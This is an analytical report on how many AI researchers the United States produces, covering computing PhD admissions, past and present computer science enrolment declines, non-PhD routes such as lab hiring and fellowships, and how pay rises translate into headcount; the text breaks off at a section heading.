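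However, the fact that people apply to several departments doesn't by itself show that applicants are scarce. Responding departments received about 15 applications for every new student, so there would be as few applicants as places only if the average person applied to 15 of these departments. People also apply to the nearly 40% of invited departments that didn't answer the association's survey, so the true average would have to be over 20, which is hard to believe. If the average applicant sent 10 applications to responding departments, there would be about 4,700 people for 3,100 places, and at five each there would be about 9,500. Repeated applications also can't explain why admissions fell.

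Application counts don't measure how many of these people would make good researchers. The 5,955 offers went to fewer than 5,955 people, because strong applicants often receive several. If most people with an offer enrolled somewhere, a department that wanted to expand would have to admit people whom every department now rejects. Some of them would do well, since a department with 20 places has to turn down good candidates. But if universities doubled their intake, the average new student would probably be weaker.

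It is also unclear whether departments made fewer offers in 2025 or more people turned them down. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of 2025 International Student Admissions* found that international doctoral students accepted offers at steady or rising rates. If computing was similar, departments must have made fewer offers, which again suggests a shortage of places. But the survey covered all subjects, and only 17% of the council's members answered. Visa problems were the most common reason international students declined offers, so some of the missing students may have had a place and wanted to take it.

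Unlike in physics after 1970, employers' demand doesn't seem to be the limit. Only 11 of the 1,515 computing PhD graduates of 2025 whose situation is known were unemployed. The job market had shown some signs of weakness a year earlier. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of new doctorates with a definite job fell in every broad field of science and engineering, and more computing graduates took postdoctoral posts, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*.

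### How many of the doctorates are in AI?

Official counts of AI doctorates are low. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* lists 167 in artificial intelligence in 2021 and 295 in 2024, an increase of 77%. A separate category, data mining and machine learning, fell from 259 in 2022 to 220 in 2024. The two categories combined rose 11%, from 464 in 2022 to 515 in 2024, so some of the growth in "artificial intelligence" may come from a change of label.

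Both categories leave out people who wrote a thesis on AI but were counted under general computer science, by far the largest group in computing, with 1,772 doctorates. The Taulbee Survey instead groups doctorates by research speciality, and AI and machine learning have the largest share. In an earlier edition, that share was 28% of computing doctorates, according to Inside Higher Ed. The same share of the 2,982 doctorates in 2024 would be about 830. The number for the United States is probably between 500 and 900 a year, or higher if the share has grown since. This excludes people who move into AI from other subjects and those who train abroad, particularly in China.

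OpenAI added very roughly 700 employees a year, in all roles, between 2021 and March 2025. All American universities together awarded about that many AI doctorates each year.

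## Will the fall in computer science enrolment reduce the supply of researchers?

Fewer American students are choosing computer science, but this will probably have only a small effect on the number of AI researchers. Fewer than 2% of computing graduates in the United States seem to go on to a computing doctorate, and most doctoral students come from abroad. The effect would also come late, because a student who chose the subject in 2025 and stayed for a doctorate would finish in about 2037. American universities have been through two larger falls in computer science enrolment. The number of doctorates dropped by 15% after one and hardly changed after the other.

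### Two earlier busts

In 1964–65 American universities awarded 87 bachelor's degrees in computing, according to NCES (2022), the statistics office of the US Department of Education. By 2020–21 the annual number had risen to more than 100,000, though in between it sometimes fell for years at a time.

| | Peak | Trough | Fall in bachelor's degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s and 1990s | 42,337 in 1985–86 | 24,506 in 1995–96 | 42% |
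| 2000s | 59,488 in 2003–04 | 37,992 in 2008–09 | 36% |

*A History of Capacity Challenges in Computer Science* (Roberts, 2016) points out that degree counts lag enrolment. Each bust therefore began about two years before the peak in the table.

In the 1980s, computer science departments turned students away. Stanford University's *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?*, a chapter of Roberts's history, calls this a "capacity collapse". Student demand had been growing by 15% to 20% a year, but the number of computer science professors with doctorates rose only from 805 in 1975 to 837 in 1979. Fewer than 100 of the people who earned doctorates in 1979 chose academic careers, though universities had more than 650 posts to fill. Departments began to cap places in about 1984, and Berkeley admitted only students with a perfect grade average to its computing major.

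The caps explain why the bust began better than they explain why degrees kept falling for a decade. Roberts attributes the long decline to students coming to see the subject as competitive and unwelcoming, even at colleges that had no caps. If so, some of the later fall came from weak demand that the caps had caused.

The bust of the 2000s came from weak student demand. At departments that award doctorates, the number of new computer science majors halved, from 15,958 in autumn 2000 to 7,915 in autumn 2007, according to Campus Technology's *Further Declines in Computer Science, but Turnaround May Be on the Horizon* (2008). Capacity had become tight again before the bust, and in 1997–98 universities filled only about half of their open tenure-track posts. Roberts thinks enrolment caps would have returned if the technology industry hadn't collapsed first. Companies were hiring at the old rate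 again by 2004, as Stanford University's *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?* recounts, but student numbers did not rise much until after 2007. Many people believed that computing jobs would soon move abroad or be automated.

In each bust, the number of women earning computing degrees fell by about 55%, while the number of men fell by 30% to 35%.

The boom that followed was much bigger. Bachelor's degrees nearly tripled between 2008–09 and 2020–21, and reached about 122,000 in 2024. At first, degrees grew fastest at research universities. Those with the most research activity awarded an average of 65 computing degrees each in 2009 and 138 in 2015, according to the National Academies' *Assessing and Responding to the Growth of Computer Science Undergraduate Enrollments* (2018). The National Academies expected growth to level off eventually but saw no strong basis for predicting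 when.

### How large is the present fall?

In the 83 departments that the Computing Research Association has followed since 2020, the number of new computer science majors fell 12.9%, from 23,712 in 2024 to 20,664 in 2025. Total enrolment fell only 4.1%, because most students had started before 2025. The number of degrees awarded reached a record 32,266, and will start to drop when the smaller classes graduate. Even after the fall, the number of new majors was 19% higher than in 2020.

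Across all computing fields, by contrast, the number of new bachelor's students rose 1.2% in 95 departments that reported in both 2024 and 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. This may differ from the computer science figure because the two cover different groups of departments, but some students may also have chosen a neighbouring subject such as information science. Total enrolment in all computing fields still fell, by 3.1%.

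National counts show a steeper fall. Computer science enrolment at four-year colleges dropped 8.1% in autumn 2025, from about 659,700 students to 606,100, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. It dropped another 12.4% in autumn 2026, while undergraduate enrolment in all subjects rose slightly, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). If that preliminary figure holds, four-year colleges have lost about a fifth of their computer science students in two years. The decline in the 2000s was deeper, but the current one is still getting worse.

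The number of students in computer science classes has fallen less. A study by the economist Jacob Light, reported by The Next Web, used records from 1,019 colleges and found a drop of about 4.6% at the average college in 2025–26. One likely reason is that students majoring in other subjects still take computing classes.

Enrolment declined in 62% of computing departments in 2025–26, as Hakia's *Computer Science Enrollment Drops 15%* reports. People sometimes misread this figure as the size of the fall. If 62% of departments each lost a tenth of their students and the rest lost none, total enrolment would fall by about 6%.

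Master's programmes have shrunk more than bachelor's programmes. Total master's enrolment fell about 26% in computer science, according to the Computing Research Association, and 24.9% in all computing fields. The number of new master's students fell 15.0%, from 22,681 to 19,282. Departments that started with 59,107 master's students, graduated 27,515 and admitted 19,282 should have had about 50,900, but they reported 44,363. Some students may have left without a degree, and slightly different sets of departments answered each question.

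The main cause of the fall in master's students is a shortage of international students, which Michigan Public (2026) links to visa disruption and cancelled research funding. Only about a third of computing master's students in 2023 were American citizens or permanent residents, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information sciences master's and doctoral student demographics*. The fall is therefore weak evidence that Americans have lost interest in computing.

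### Are there still jobs for young graduates?

Employers are hiring fewer young people for the kinds of work AI can do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

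The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young workers, not because more of them lost their jobs. Base pay was hardly affected, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of pay in technology.

AI may not be the whole cause. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. They call their results descriptive, not causal. Researchers also disagree about whether there is any effect. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites studies that found declines among young workers in the United States and Sweden, and others that found no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models appeared. In some settings, the apparent effect is much weaker once researchers account for remote work.

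The 19% also covers many occupations, including customer service, so it is not an estimate for computing graduates. The result persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations. Students can still reasonably worry about finding a first job as a programmer, which could reduce enrolment whether or not AI is to blame.

### Will students come back?

In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman proposed that markets for engineers and scientists swing because training takes years. High pay attracts students, but they graduate together several years later. Pay then falls, fewer students enrol, and eventually there is another shortage. Economists call this a cobweb model, after the pattern it makes on a graph of supply and demand.

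In an invented example, 60,000 students normally graduate each year and start on $100,000. Every extra 1,000 graduates lower starting pay by $1,000, and every extra $1,000 of pay attracts 500 more students, who graduate after four years. Then a brief shortage of programmers raises pay to $120,000.

| Year | Graduates | Starting pay | Students who enrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | $120,000 | 70,000 |
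| 4 | 70,000 | $90,000 | 55,000 |
| 8 | 55,000 | $105,000 | 62,500 |
| 12 | 62,500 | $97,500 | 58,750 |

The swings halve each time because an extra $1,000 attracts only 500 students. If it attracted 1,000, the swings would stay the same size, and if it attracted more, they would grow.

The model assumes that students look at today's pay and don't realise that everyone else is doing the same. *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), by Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen, disputes this, finding that engineering students respond to the careers they expect to have. In the example, students who knew that the shortage was brief would not rush to enrol at $120,000. In their account, enrolment can still rise and fall, but because demand for engineers changes rather than because students keep making the same mistake.

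Part of Freeman's account fits what is happening now. Students who enrolled in the surge after the pandemic graduated in record numbers in 2025, just as employers were hiring fewer beginners. Pay hasn't fallen much, but a lower chance of finding a job could put students off in the same way as lower pay.

Ryoo and Rosen's account fits better, because many students worry about what AI will do to the work by the time they graduate. Hakia cites a survey in which 64% of the computer science majors who were pessimistic about their prospects named generative AI as a factor. This support is only tentative, because Light lists five possible causes of the fall, including weaker preparation in maths and the rise of data science, and his data can't separate them.

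How long the fall lasts depends on which account is right. In the cobweb model, small classes would start graduating in about 2029, employers would have to compete for graduates, and enrolment would recover. If students instead choose based on the careers they expect, they will return only when those careers look good again, which may not happen if AI keeps taking over junior programming.

Students can also misjudge the future job market. In the 2000s they stayed away from computer science for years after hiring had recovered, which is hard to explain if they were either following current pay or forecasting well. Enrolment could therefore stay low for several years even if the job market for young programmers improves soon.

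### How many of these students would have become researchers?

Very few of them would have earned a doctorate. Of the 2,982 people who earned computing doctorates in 2024, 38% had a bachelor's degree in the same field, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. That is about 1,140 people. The median recipient had finished a bachelor's degree 8.2 years earlier, in about 2016, when American universities awarded about 64,000 of them in computing. Even if all 1,140 had studied in the United States, they would be only 1.8% of that class. (A few of their classmates earned doctorates abroad or in other subjects.)

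These figures also imply a limit on how far a bust could reduce the number of doctorates. Suppose that American bachelor's degrees in computing fell by 40%, and that universities didn't replace any of the missing doctoral students. If every doctoral student with a computing degree had earned it in the United States, the number of doctorates would fall by about 15%. But American citizens and permanent residents made up only 38% of doctoral students in 2023. If 38% of those had a computing degree, the number would fall by about 6%. Universities could reduce the fall further by admitting some of the many applicants they now turn away.

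The fall in master's students could affect research sooner, since a master's degree takes only about two years. About 72% of people who received computing doctorates in 2024 had earned a master's degree on the way, and some people join a lab straight after a master's degree. But many master's students become ordinary software engineers, so a one-quarter fall in enrolment doesn't imply a similar fall in future researchers.

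#### Are the strongest students leaving?

If only one or two graduates in a hundred become researchers, the choices of the best students matter much more than total enrolment. At Princeton, one of the most selective universities in the United States, the number of students choosing the engineering degree in computer science fell by about half over three classes, from 150 to 117 and then to 74 (Opperman, 2025, *Computer Science Majors Decline, Consistent with Nationwide Trends*). These figures leave out students who take the subject as an arts degree.

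High schools show similar signs. The number of students taking the harder of the two Advanced Placement exams in computing, which requires programming in Java, fell about 17% between 2024 and 2026, according to the newsletter techunpacked. The number taking the broader computing exam fell only about 7%, while the numbers taking biology, chemistry and introductory physics grew by double-digit percentages.

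But across the country the losses don't seem to be concentrated at the top. In autumn 2025, total computer science enrolment fell about half as much in the Computing Research Association's 83 doctorate-granting departments as at four-year colleges overall. In spring 2026 it fell more at two-year colleges (11.2%) than at four-year colleges (8.4%), according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026). Computer science students were also the least likely among the ten most popular majors to return for a second year (85.0%, compared with 93.1% in engineering). This suggests the boom had brought in many students who were not well suited to the subject, and some of the recent fall may be similar students choosing something else.

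Strong students who leave computer science may still become AI researchers. At Princeton, more students now choose electrical and computer engineering, and many engineers take computer science as a second subject. The National Student Clearinghouse found that students were not leaving science and technology in general. Nearly 80,000 were studying data science and analytics by autumn 2025, though this total doesn't show how many would otherwise have chosen computer science.

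Some students are moving from computer science to degrees in AI. Computer science majors across the University of California fell 6% in 2025, to 12,652, according to TechSpot. Government Technology's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s* reports that the exception was San Diego, the only campus with an AI major. The number of computer science majors can therefore fall while the number of students learning to build AI systems rises. Students who move into electrical engineering, data science or mathematics can also still earn a doctorate in computing, since most people who earn one started in a different field.

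### What happened to doctorates after the earlier busts?

The number of computing doctorates peaked at 887 in 1994–95, nine years after the peak in bachelor's degrees, and then fell 15%, to 752 in 2001–02. The timing fits a shortage of bachelor's graduates from the late 1980s. But by 2003–04 the number had risen to 909, even though those finishing doctorates then came mostly from the smallest bachelor's classes of the mid-1990s.

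The dot-com boom, rather than the first bust, probably caused some of the 15% fall in doctorates. Most of those who finished a doctorate around 2001 had started in the mid-1990s, when technology companies were beginning to hire rapidly. In 1999 the Computing Research Association was concerned that industry was taking students who would otherwise have stayed for an advanced degree.

After the second bust, growth in doctorates only paused. The number awarded stayed just under 2,000 a year from 2014–15 to 2016–17, when the small bachelor's classes of the late 2000s would have been finishing their doctorates, and then rose to 2,572 by 2020–21. If the present bust eventually cut doctorates by 15%, the United States would award about 2,500 a year instead of 2,982, close to the 2020–21 number.

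A poor job market can increase the number of doctoral students. Doctorates more than doubled between 2001–02 and 2007–08, and many of those graduates had started around the dot-com crash, when good industry jobs were harder to find. Something similar may be happening now. In departments that the Computing Research Association has tracked, doctoral applications from American residents rose 44% between 2022 and 2025, from 4,444 to 6,419. However, some of these may be repeat applications, and admissions fell in 2025.

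Fewer undergraduates could also reduce doctoral places more quickly, because departments would need fewer doctoral students to teach them. Princeton has hired fewer teaching assistants, and its master's programme has shrunk slightly as a result. As with a cut in grants, most of the loss would come from one year's admissions. If the departments in the Computing Research Association's survey cut their teaching posts by 10%, they would admit about 770 fewer doctoral students, or a quarter of a year's intake.

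Universities don't have to make such cuts. The median department has about 34 bachelor's students for every tenure-track professor, so it could keep its teaching assistants and run smaller classes. Professors would also have more time for doctoral students. In the early 1980s, they complained that teaching undergraduates left them too little time to supervise research. After undergraduate numbers fell, the number of doctorates awarded each year rose from 344 in 1985–86 to 887 in 1994–95. Much of that rise came from people who had graduated in the large bachelor's classes of the early 1980s, but the fall in undergraduate numbers didn't prevent it.

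## Do people need a PhD to do frontier AI research?

People don't need a PhD to do frontier AI research. About half of Anthropic's technical staff have no PhD, and some never went to college, according to its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. Labs can therefore hire more researchers even if universities don't train more. Many people without a doctorate enter the field as engineers or through fellowships, which pay them for a few months while an experienced researcher supervises their project. These routes are much faster than a doctorate, but they probably produce only a few hundred new researchers a year.

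### How many frontier researchers have no doctorate?

Labs' reports on new models often name hundreds of contributors but not their degrees, so the evidence comes from companies' own statements, leaks and résumés. In July 2025 an X user posted a list of the 44 people in Meta's superintelligence team, which NDTV summarised. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* reports that the user said the list came from an anonymous Meta employee. BestHub analysed about 1,680 résumés of Anthropic engineers. *What share of Europe's AI engineers hold an elite-university degree?* (Sangarde-Brown, 2026) covers a much wider group, as do Stanford HAI's figures for American authors and inventors.

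| Group | Share without a doctorate |
|---|---|
| Meta's superintelligence team | about 25% |
| Anthropic's technical staff | about 50% |
| American AI authors and inventors | 58% |
| Anthropic engineers, from résumés | 86% |
| AI engineers in Europe | 92% |

Meta's team is unusual because the company offered enormous sums to well-known researchers, and 60% of the team came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Even so, about 11 of its 44 members had no PhD.

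The two Anthropic figures are hard to reconcile. "Technical staff" includes researchers as well as engineers, but even if every researcher had a PhD, researchers would have to make up about 42% of the technical staff for both figures to be right. That seems high, since *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research accounted for only 12% of Anthropic's open roles in March 2026. Anthropic may have first written its statement when it was smaller and did relatively more research. The résumés are also incomplete, since only 585 of them list Python, the main programming language of machine learning. A fair guess is that between a quarter and a half of the people doing research at frontier labs have no doctorate.

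The share of AI researchers without PhDs may have risen. The investment firm SignalFire, in *Hire from these 9 AI-vy League companies, not Ivy League schools*, found in January 2024 that the proportion of AI hires with PhDs had fallen since a peak in 2015. SignalFire thought this was partly because companies wanted more people than the top universities could supply.

### Engineering jobs, residencies and fellowships

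Research engineering is probably the largest route. Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, and promises them as much influence over the company's direction as anyone else. Engineers there do a lot of research, and all of the company's papers have engineers as authors, often first authors. But Anthropic offers no internships, so applicants have to learn to build software elsewhere first.

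Some labs hire people before they finish a degree. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop its o1 reasoning model, said in November 2026 that promising students should leave university and join a lab now, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. Brown had hired people who left without completing their final undergraduate year, and he said they did exceptionally well. He gives this advice partly because he expects rapid progress over the next two years, with AI increasingly helping to build its successors. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will probably finish in about 2032.

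OpenAI also runs a residency for people from fields such as physics, neuroscience and software engineering who have no formal machine learning experience. It lasts six months and pays $18,333 a month, according to the dataexec1 newsletter's *AI Engineering Hiring Trends 2026*.

Two fellowships publish more about their results. The Anthropic Fellows Program pairs each fellow with a mentor at the company. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a nonprofit whose mentors come from several labs and research groups. The table draws on Anthropic's announcements, the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

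| | Anthropic Fellows | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | 12 weeks (summer 2026) |
| Stipend | $3,850 a week | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Compute budget | about $15,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Fellows | more than 200 since early 2025 | about 120 per cohort, with three cohorts a year planned |
| Later work | more than 35% joined Anthropic full-time | about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security |

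About 120 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 received offers, or about 5%, according to MATS (2026). The 80% who stay in the field include people in policy jobs, so publications are a narrower measure of research. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracked 199 fellows who last took part in one of six earlier cohorts, and 146 of them (73%) had published at least one paper since.

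Both programmes mainly train people for AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable and prevent them from causing harm. Only some of this work improves the models; the rest measures their behaviour. Anthropic has since added tracks in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and in the performance of machine learning systems, according to USC Viterbi (2026).

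The median computing doctorate takes 5.7 years, about 17 times as long as a four-month fellowship. MATS accepts about 80% of fellows who apply for an extension, which funds another six months by default. That brings the total to about nine months. The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly fellowships train researchers, since many fellows arrive with years of programming or scientific work behind them and still have a lot to learn when they leave. But someone who can go straight from a bachelor's degree to a fellowship and then a lab starts work about five years earlier than someone who takes a doctorate first.

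Fellowships are not much cheaper per person than PhDs. Four months of stipend and compute for an Anthropic fellow cost about $127,000. A doctoral student paid the median nine-month stipend of $27,400 each year would receive about $156,000 over 5.7 years, not counting fees or summer pay.

### Can many people learn to do this work?

People without PhDs may do well at labs because the skills are quick to learn. If so, labs could retrain large numbers of programmers and physicists. But labs may instead be choosing a few exceptional people who would do well almost anywhere, in which case they may already be hiring most of the people who could do the work.

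About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no machine learning experience when they joined, so people can learn it on the job. But Anthropic selected them, and they may be much better than the average programmer. Brown's advice is also meant only for promising students.

The growth of the fellowships is a better test, because if very few people can do the work, results should get worse as programmes expand. Anthropic planned a pilot with 10 to 15 fellows, and more than 200 have now taken part. Over 80% of one early cohort produced papers, while over 65% of all fellows in the programme have published. Later fellows may have been weaker, but the most recent ones have also had less time to publish. MATS grew from about 80 places in winter 2024–25 to about 120 now. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four successive cohorts. This is weak evidence that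 quality held up, since mentors may grade fellows against each other.

MATS rejects about 95% of its applicants, some of whom might have succeeded. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared mentors' ratings of fellows with what the programme knew when they applied, including their education, a coding test and reviewers' scores. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows, this information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. No single item predicted ratings strongly in all three cohorts. High scores on the coding test helped people get in but were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings. If MATS can't tell which of its good applicants will do best, it must be rejecting some who would have done as well as those it admits.

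These results cover only people who got in, so they understate how informative applications are across the whole pool. The weakest applicants might well have struggled. About 600 people reached the final round for 120 places, so MATS could probably double or triple its intake without much loss of quality. A tenfold increase would mean accepting more than half of all applicants, and MATS already thinks the applicant pool limits the quality of its fellows more than its selection method does.

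### Mentors, compute and jobs

MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, or about one fellow per mentor, while a computing professor has about four doctoral students at a time. But fellows stay for only a few months, so a mentor who took part in all three cohorts in a year would supervise three or four people. By comparison, the median computing department awards 0.45 doctorates per professor each year.

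*MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 people applied to be mentors in winter 2024–25 and together asked for 223 fellows, when MATS expected to accept only 80. Some of the applicants may not have been good mentors, but the programme clearly had more offers of supervision than places for fellows. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found that alumni valued mentorship and their peers most, and that 30% would have taken part without any stipend. MATS could therefore probably take more fellows on the same budget by paying each one less, although this would exclude people who can't afford to work for little or nothing.

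The number of mentors can also grow faster than the number of professors. Suppose each mentor trains one fellow a year, and one fellow in five becomes a mentor three years later. If no mentors stopped, their number would grow by about 14% a year and double in a little over five years. The number of computing professors would take 30 years to double at its recent growth rate. The main drawback is that mentoring leaves senior researchers less time for their own work.

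Fellows have more compute than most doctoral students. Anthropic's compute budget of $15,000 a month per fellow comes to $180,000 a year, while a mid-sized American computing department has perhaps $70,000 a year in outside research money per doctoral student to cover all expenses. But $180,000 is still far too little to train a frontier model. Anthropic's fellows mostly run experiments on open-source models or through public interfaces, so they learn how to study existing models but not how to build the next one.

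Few people have that second skill. Fortune (2026) describes a relatively small group of researchers and engineers with experience of training and improving frontier models. A Brookings article cites an AI specialist's earlier estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world could build a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. Only a few companies train such models, so the number of people who can learn how depends on how many those companies hire.

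Research makes up a small share of the labs' openings. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found that research accounted for 7% of open roles at OpenAI, compared with 28% for sales and related work. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. Openings are only a rough guide to hiring, because one advert can lead to ten hires or none. Labs may also want fewer beginners as AI writes more of their code. If fellowships grow faster than research jobs, more of their graduates will compete for the same jobs, as physics graduates did after 1970.

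### What does a PhD still provide?

Employers still ask for advanced degrees for some work on the core methods. Anthropic listed a master's degree or PhD as a qualification for a job researching model architecture, algorithms and optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training). It said applicants needed no formal education credentials for a job in alignment research, which studies how to make models behave as their developers intend. Someone with only a master's could also qualify for the first job, and two adverts can't establish a general rule.

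A doctorate gives students several years to learn to choose a problem and keep working on it when the first attempts fail. Anthropic's fellows get less practice at choosing problems, because they pick from projects that mentors propose. That practice probably matters most for people who will lead their own research.

Much of a doctorate's value may come from showing employers that someone can do research. Fellowships provide some of the same proof. Of the 123 alumni who answered a 2025 survey by the MATS fellowship, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés and 21 with providing a mentor's reference. The respondents were probably more successful than the average fellow.

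The high share of PhDs among senior researchers may partly reflect their age. Brown has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University and, when asked about it, said he earned it before the current AI boom. People who entered the field ten years ago had fewer ways to learn outside a university, so the share of PhDs on Meta's team may be weak evidence of what a new researcher needs.

### How many people enter without a doctorate each year?

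OpenAI has roughly 50 research openings. If it fills that list three times a year and hires one to three people per opening, it hires 150 to 450 researchers a year. Five labs hiring at that rate would take on 750 to 2,250 a year. Many of these people already do AI research elsewhere, so hiring them doesn't increase the total number of researchers. At Anthropic, about half of the technical staff have no PhD, and about half were new to machine learning when they joined. If these two traits are independent, about a quarter of the technical staff entered the field at Anthropic without a PhD. The estimate assumes the same share at all five labs.

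MATS would have about 360 fellows a year if all three cohorts were the size of the latest one. When *Apply to MATS 9.0* came out, more than 200 of the program's first 450 or so alumni worked at labs, safety institutes and similar organisations. The estimate counts only 25% to 50% of MATS fellows, because others go into policy, have or are studying for a doctorate, or join one of the five labs. Anthropic has had about 120 fellows a year. The figure for labs already includes those it hires, so the estimate adds only the 10% to 30% who do research elsewhere.

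| Route | People a year | Share counted | New researchers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research hires at five frontier labs | 750–2,250 | 25% | 190–560 |
| MATS | 360 | 25–50% | 90–180 |
| Anthropic Fellows who go elsewhere | 120 | 10–30% | 10–40 |
| Total | | | about 300–800 |

This is close to the 500 to 900 AI doctorates that American universities award each year. The least certain assumption is the 25% for labs. The total would be about 100 to 220 if everyone who was new to machine learning had a doctorate in another subject, such as physics, and about 500 to 1,300 if none of them did. The estimate leaves out start-ups, Chinese labs and most other technology companies, so the worldwide number is probably higher. It also leaves out experienced scientists with doctorates who switch to AI, often for the pay.

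## How many more AI researchers does higher pay bring in?

Higher pay probably brings in few new AI researchers in the first year or two, and many more over a decade. A company that offers more money can fill its own jobs within months by hiring AI researchers from other employers, but the field grows only if people switch from other work or more students choose AI.

| What people do when pay rises | How long it takes | Does the field grow? |
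|---|---|---|
| Researchers move to another employer | weeks to months | no |
| People switch from other fields | about six months to a few years | yes |
| More students choose the subject | four years to a bachelor's degree, about twelve to a doctorate | yes |

Higher pay can also keep researchers from leaving the field, although a few may earn so much that they retire early.

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which the number of workers rises when pay rises by 1%. If it is 0.5, a 10% pay rise brings in about 5% more people. One company faces a much higher elasticity than the whole field, because it can hire its rivals' staff. Elasticity is also higher over ten years than over one, because students have time to graduate.

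### How much of the money turns into people?

Total spending on researchers' pay is the number of researchers times average pay. The economist Paul Romer based an argument about research policy on this identity in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001). He points out that spending can double without adding a single researcher if pay doubles.

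Call the number of researchers N, average pay w and total pay E, so that E = N × w. If the elasticity is e at every level of pay, then N is proportional to w^e, and E is proportional to w^(1+e). So when total pay doubles:

**pay per person rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1+e)), and headcount by a factor of 2^(e/(1+e))**

| Supply elasticity | Headcount after total pay doubles | Pay per person | Increase in total pay needed to double headcount |
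|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 2.00 times | impossible |
| 0.14 | 1.09 times | 1.84 times | about 280-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.26 times | 1.59 times | 8-fold |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times | 4-fold |
| 2 | 1.59 times | 1.26 times | 2.8-fold |
| 5 | 1.78 times | 1.12 times | 2.3-fold |

A pay rise increases headcount only once, so employers who rely on pay to keep the workforce growing have to keep raising it. Suppose they want 60% more researchers every year and can attract them only with pay. With an elasticity of 2, pay has to rise 26% a year, and total pay has to double every year. With an elasticity of 0.5, pay has to rise by a factor of 2.56 every year. A salary of $300,000 would then reach about $33 million after five years, an increase no industry could afford for long.

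The workforce can grow without a pay rise, for instance if the subject becomes more popular or training gets quicker. The formula also assumes that everyone gets the same rise. An employer that pays only newcomers more can hire more people for the same money, but existing staff may object. Asianet Newsable, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes resentment at Meta among workers who earned less than the new recruits.

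### What happened when the government spent more on research?

The economist Austan Goolsbee tested the idea in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). He compared the wages of American scientists and engineers in a large government survey with changes in federal research spending from 1968 to 1994.

Between 1980 and 1984, a defence build-up raised federal research spending as a share of the economy by 11%. Goolsbee estimated, as Romer reports, that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). That contrast makes it more likely that the spending caused the pay rises.

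These figures allow a rough estimate of the elasticity. If the total paid to physicists rose by the same 11%, more than half of the increase went into higher pay per physicist, and the number of physicists grew by only about 4.5%. The elasticity would be about 0.7, and the same calculation for aeronautical engineers gives about 1.1. The true values were probably lower, because the government paid for only part of these people's work, so the total paid to them may have risen by less than 11%. Four years is also too short to start and finish a doctorate, so we can learn little from these estimates about how students respond to higher pay.

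Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high, which would mean that between a quarter and a third of the apparent effect was higher pay. Forbes ASAP reported that most of the money went into salaries instead of more research, but Goolsbee's estimate doesn't support that. Goolsbee also found that companies without federal money had to pay their scientists more, so they could afford less research.

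Romer used this evidence to argue that governments should pay for training scientists before they subsidise companies to hire them. He thought American universities responded badly to demand. When an assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science, mathematics and engineering for application materials, none supplied figures on what their graduates earned, while seven out of ten business schools did so at once. Science departments also graded harder, which discouraged students. At 21 selective universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in English.

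When American universities expanded doctoral training, most of the extra students came from abroad. The annual number of American doctorates in natural sciences and engineering rose from about 12,500 in 1986 to 19,000 in 1995, and noncitizens earned about 4,500 of the extra 6,500. Romer took this as a sign that too few Americans were leaving college with science degrees. Bad job prospects for new doctorates may also have discouraged Americans, but Romer thought these prospects mattered mainly after 1990 and that they couldn't explain the lack of growth in engineering and computer science degrees.

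His diagnosis fits AI in one respect, because computing departments already have more applicants than doctoral places. Higher pay for graduates would therefore do little to increase the number of doctorates unless universities added places.

One objection to Romer is that research money also buys equipment, which manufacturers can make more of. He replied that universities spent only 5% to 7% of their research budgets on equipment. That reply is much weaker for AI, because salaries are a much smaller share of the cost of training models than of university research.

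### Do other studies find the same?

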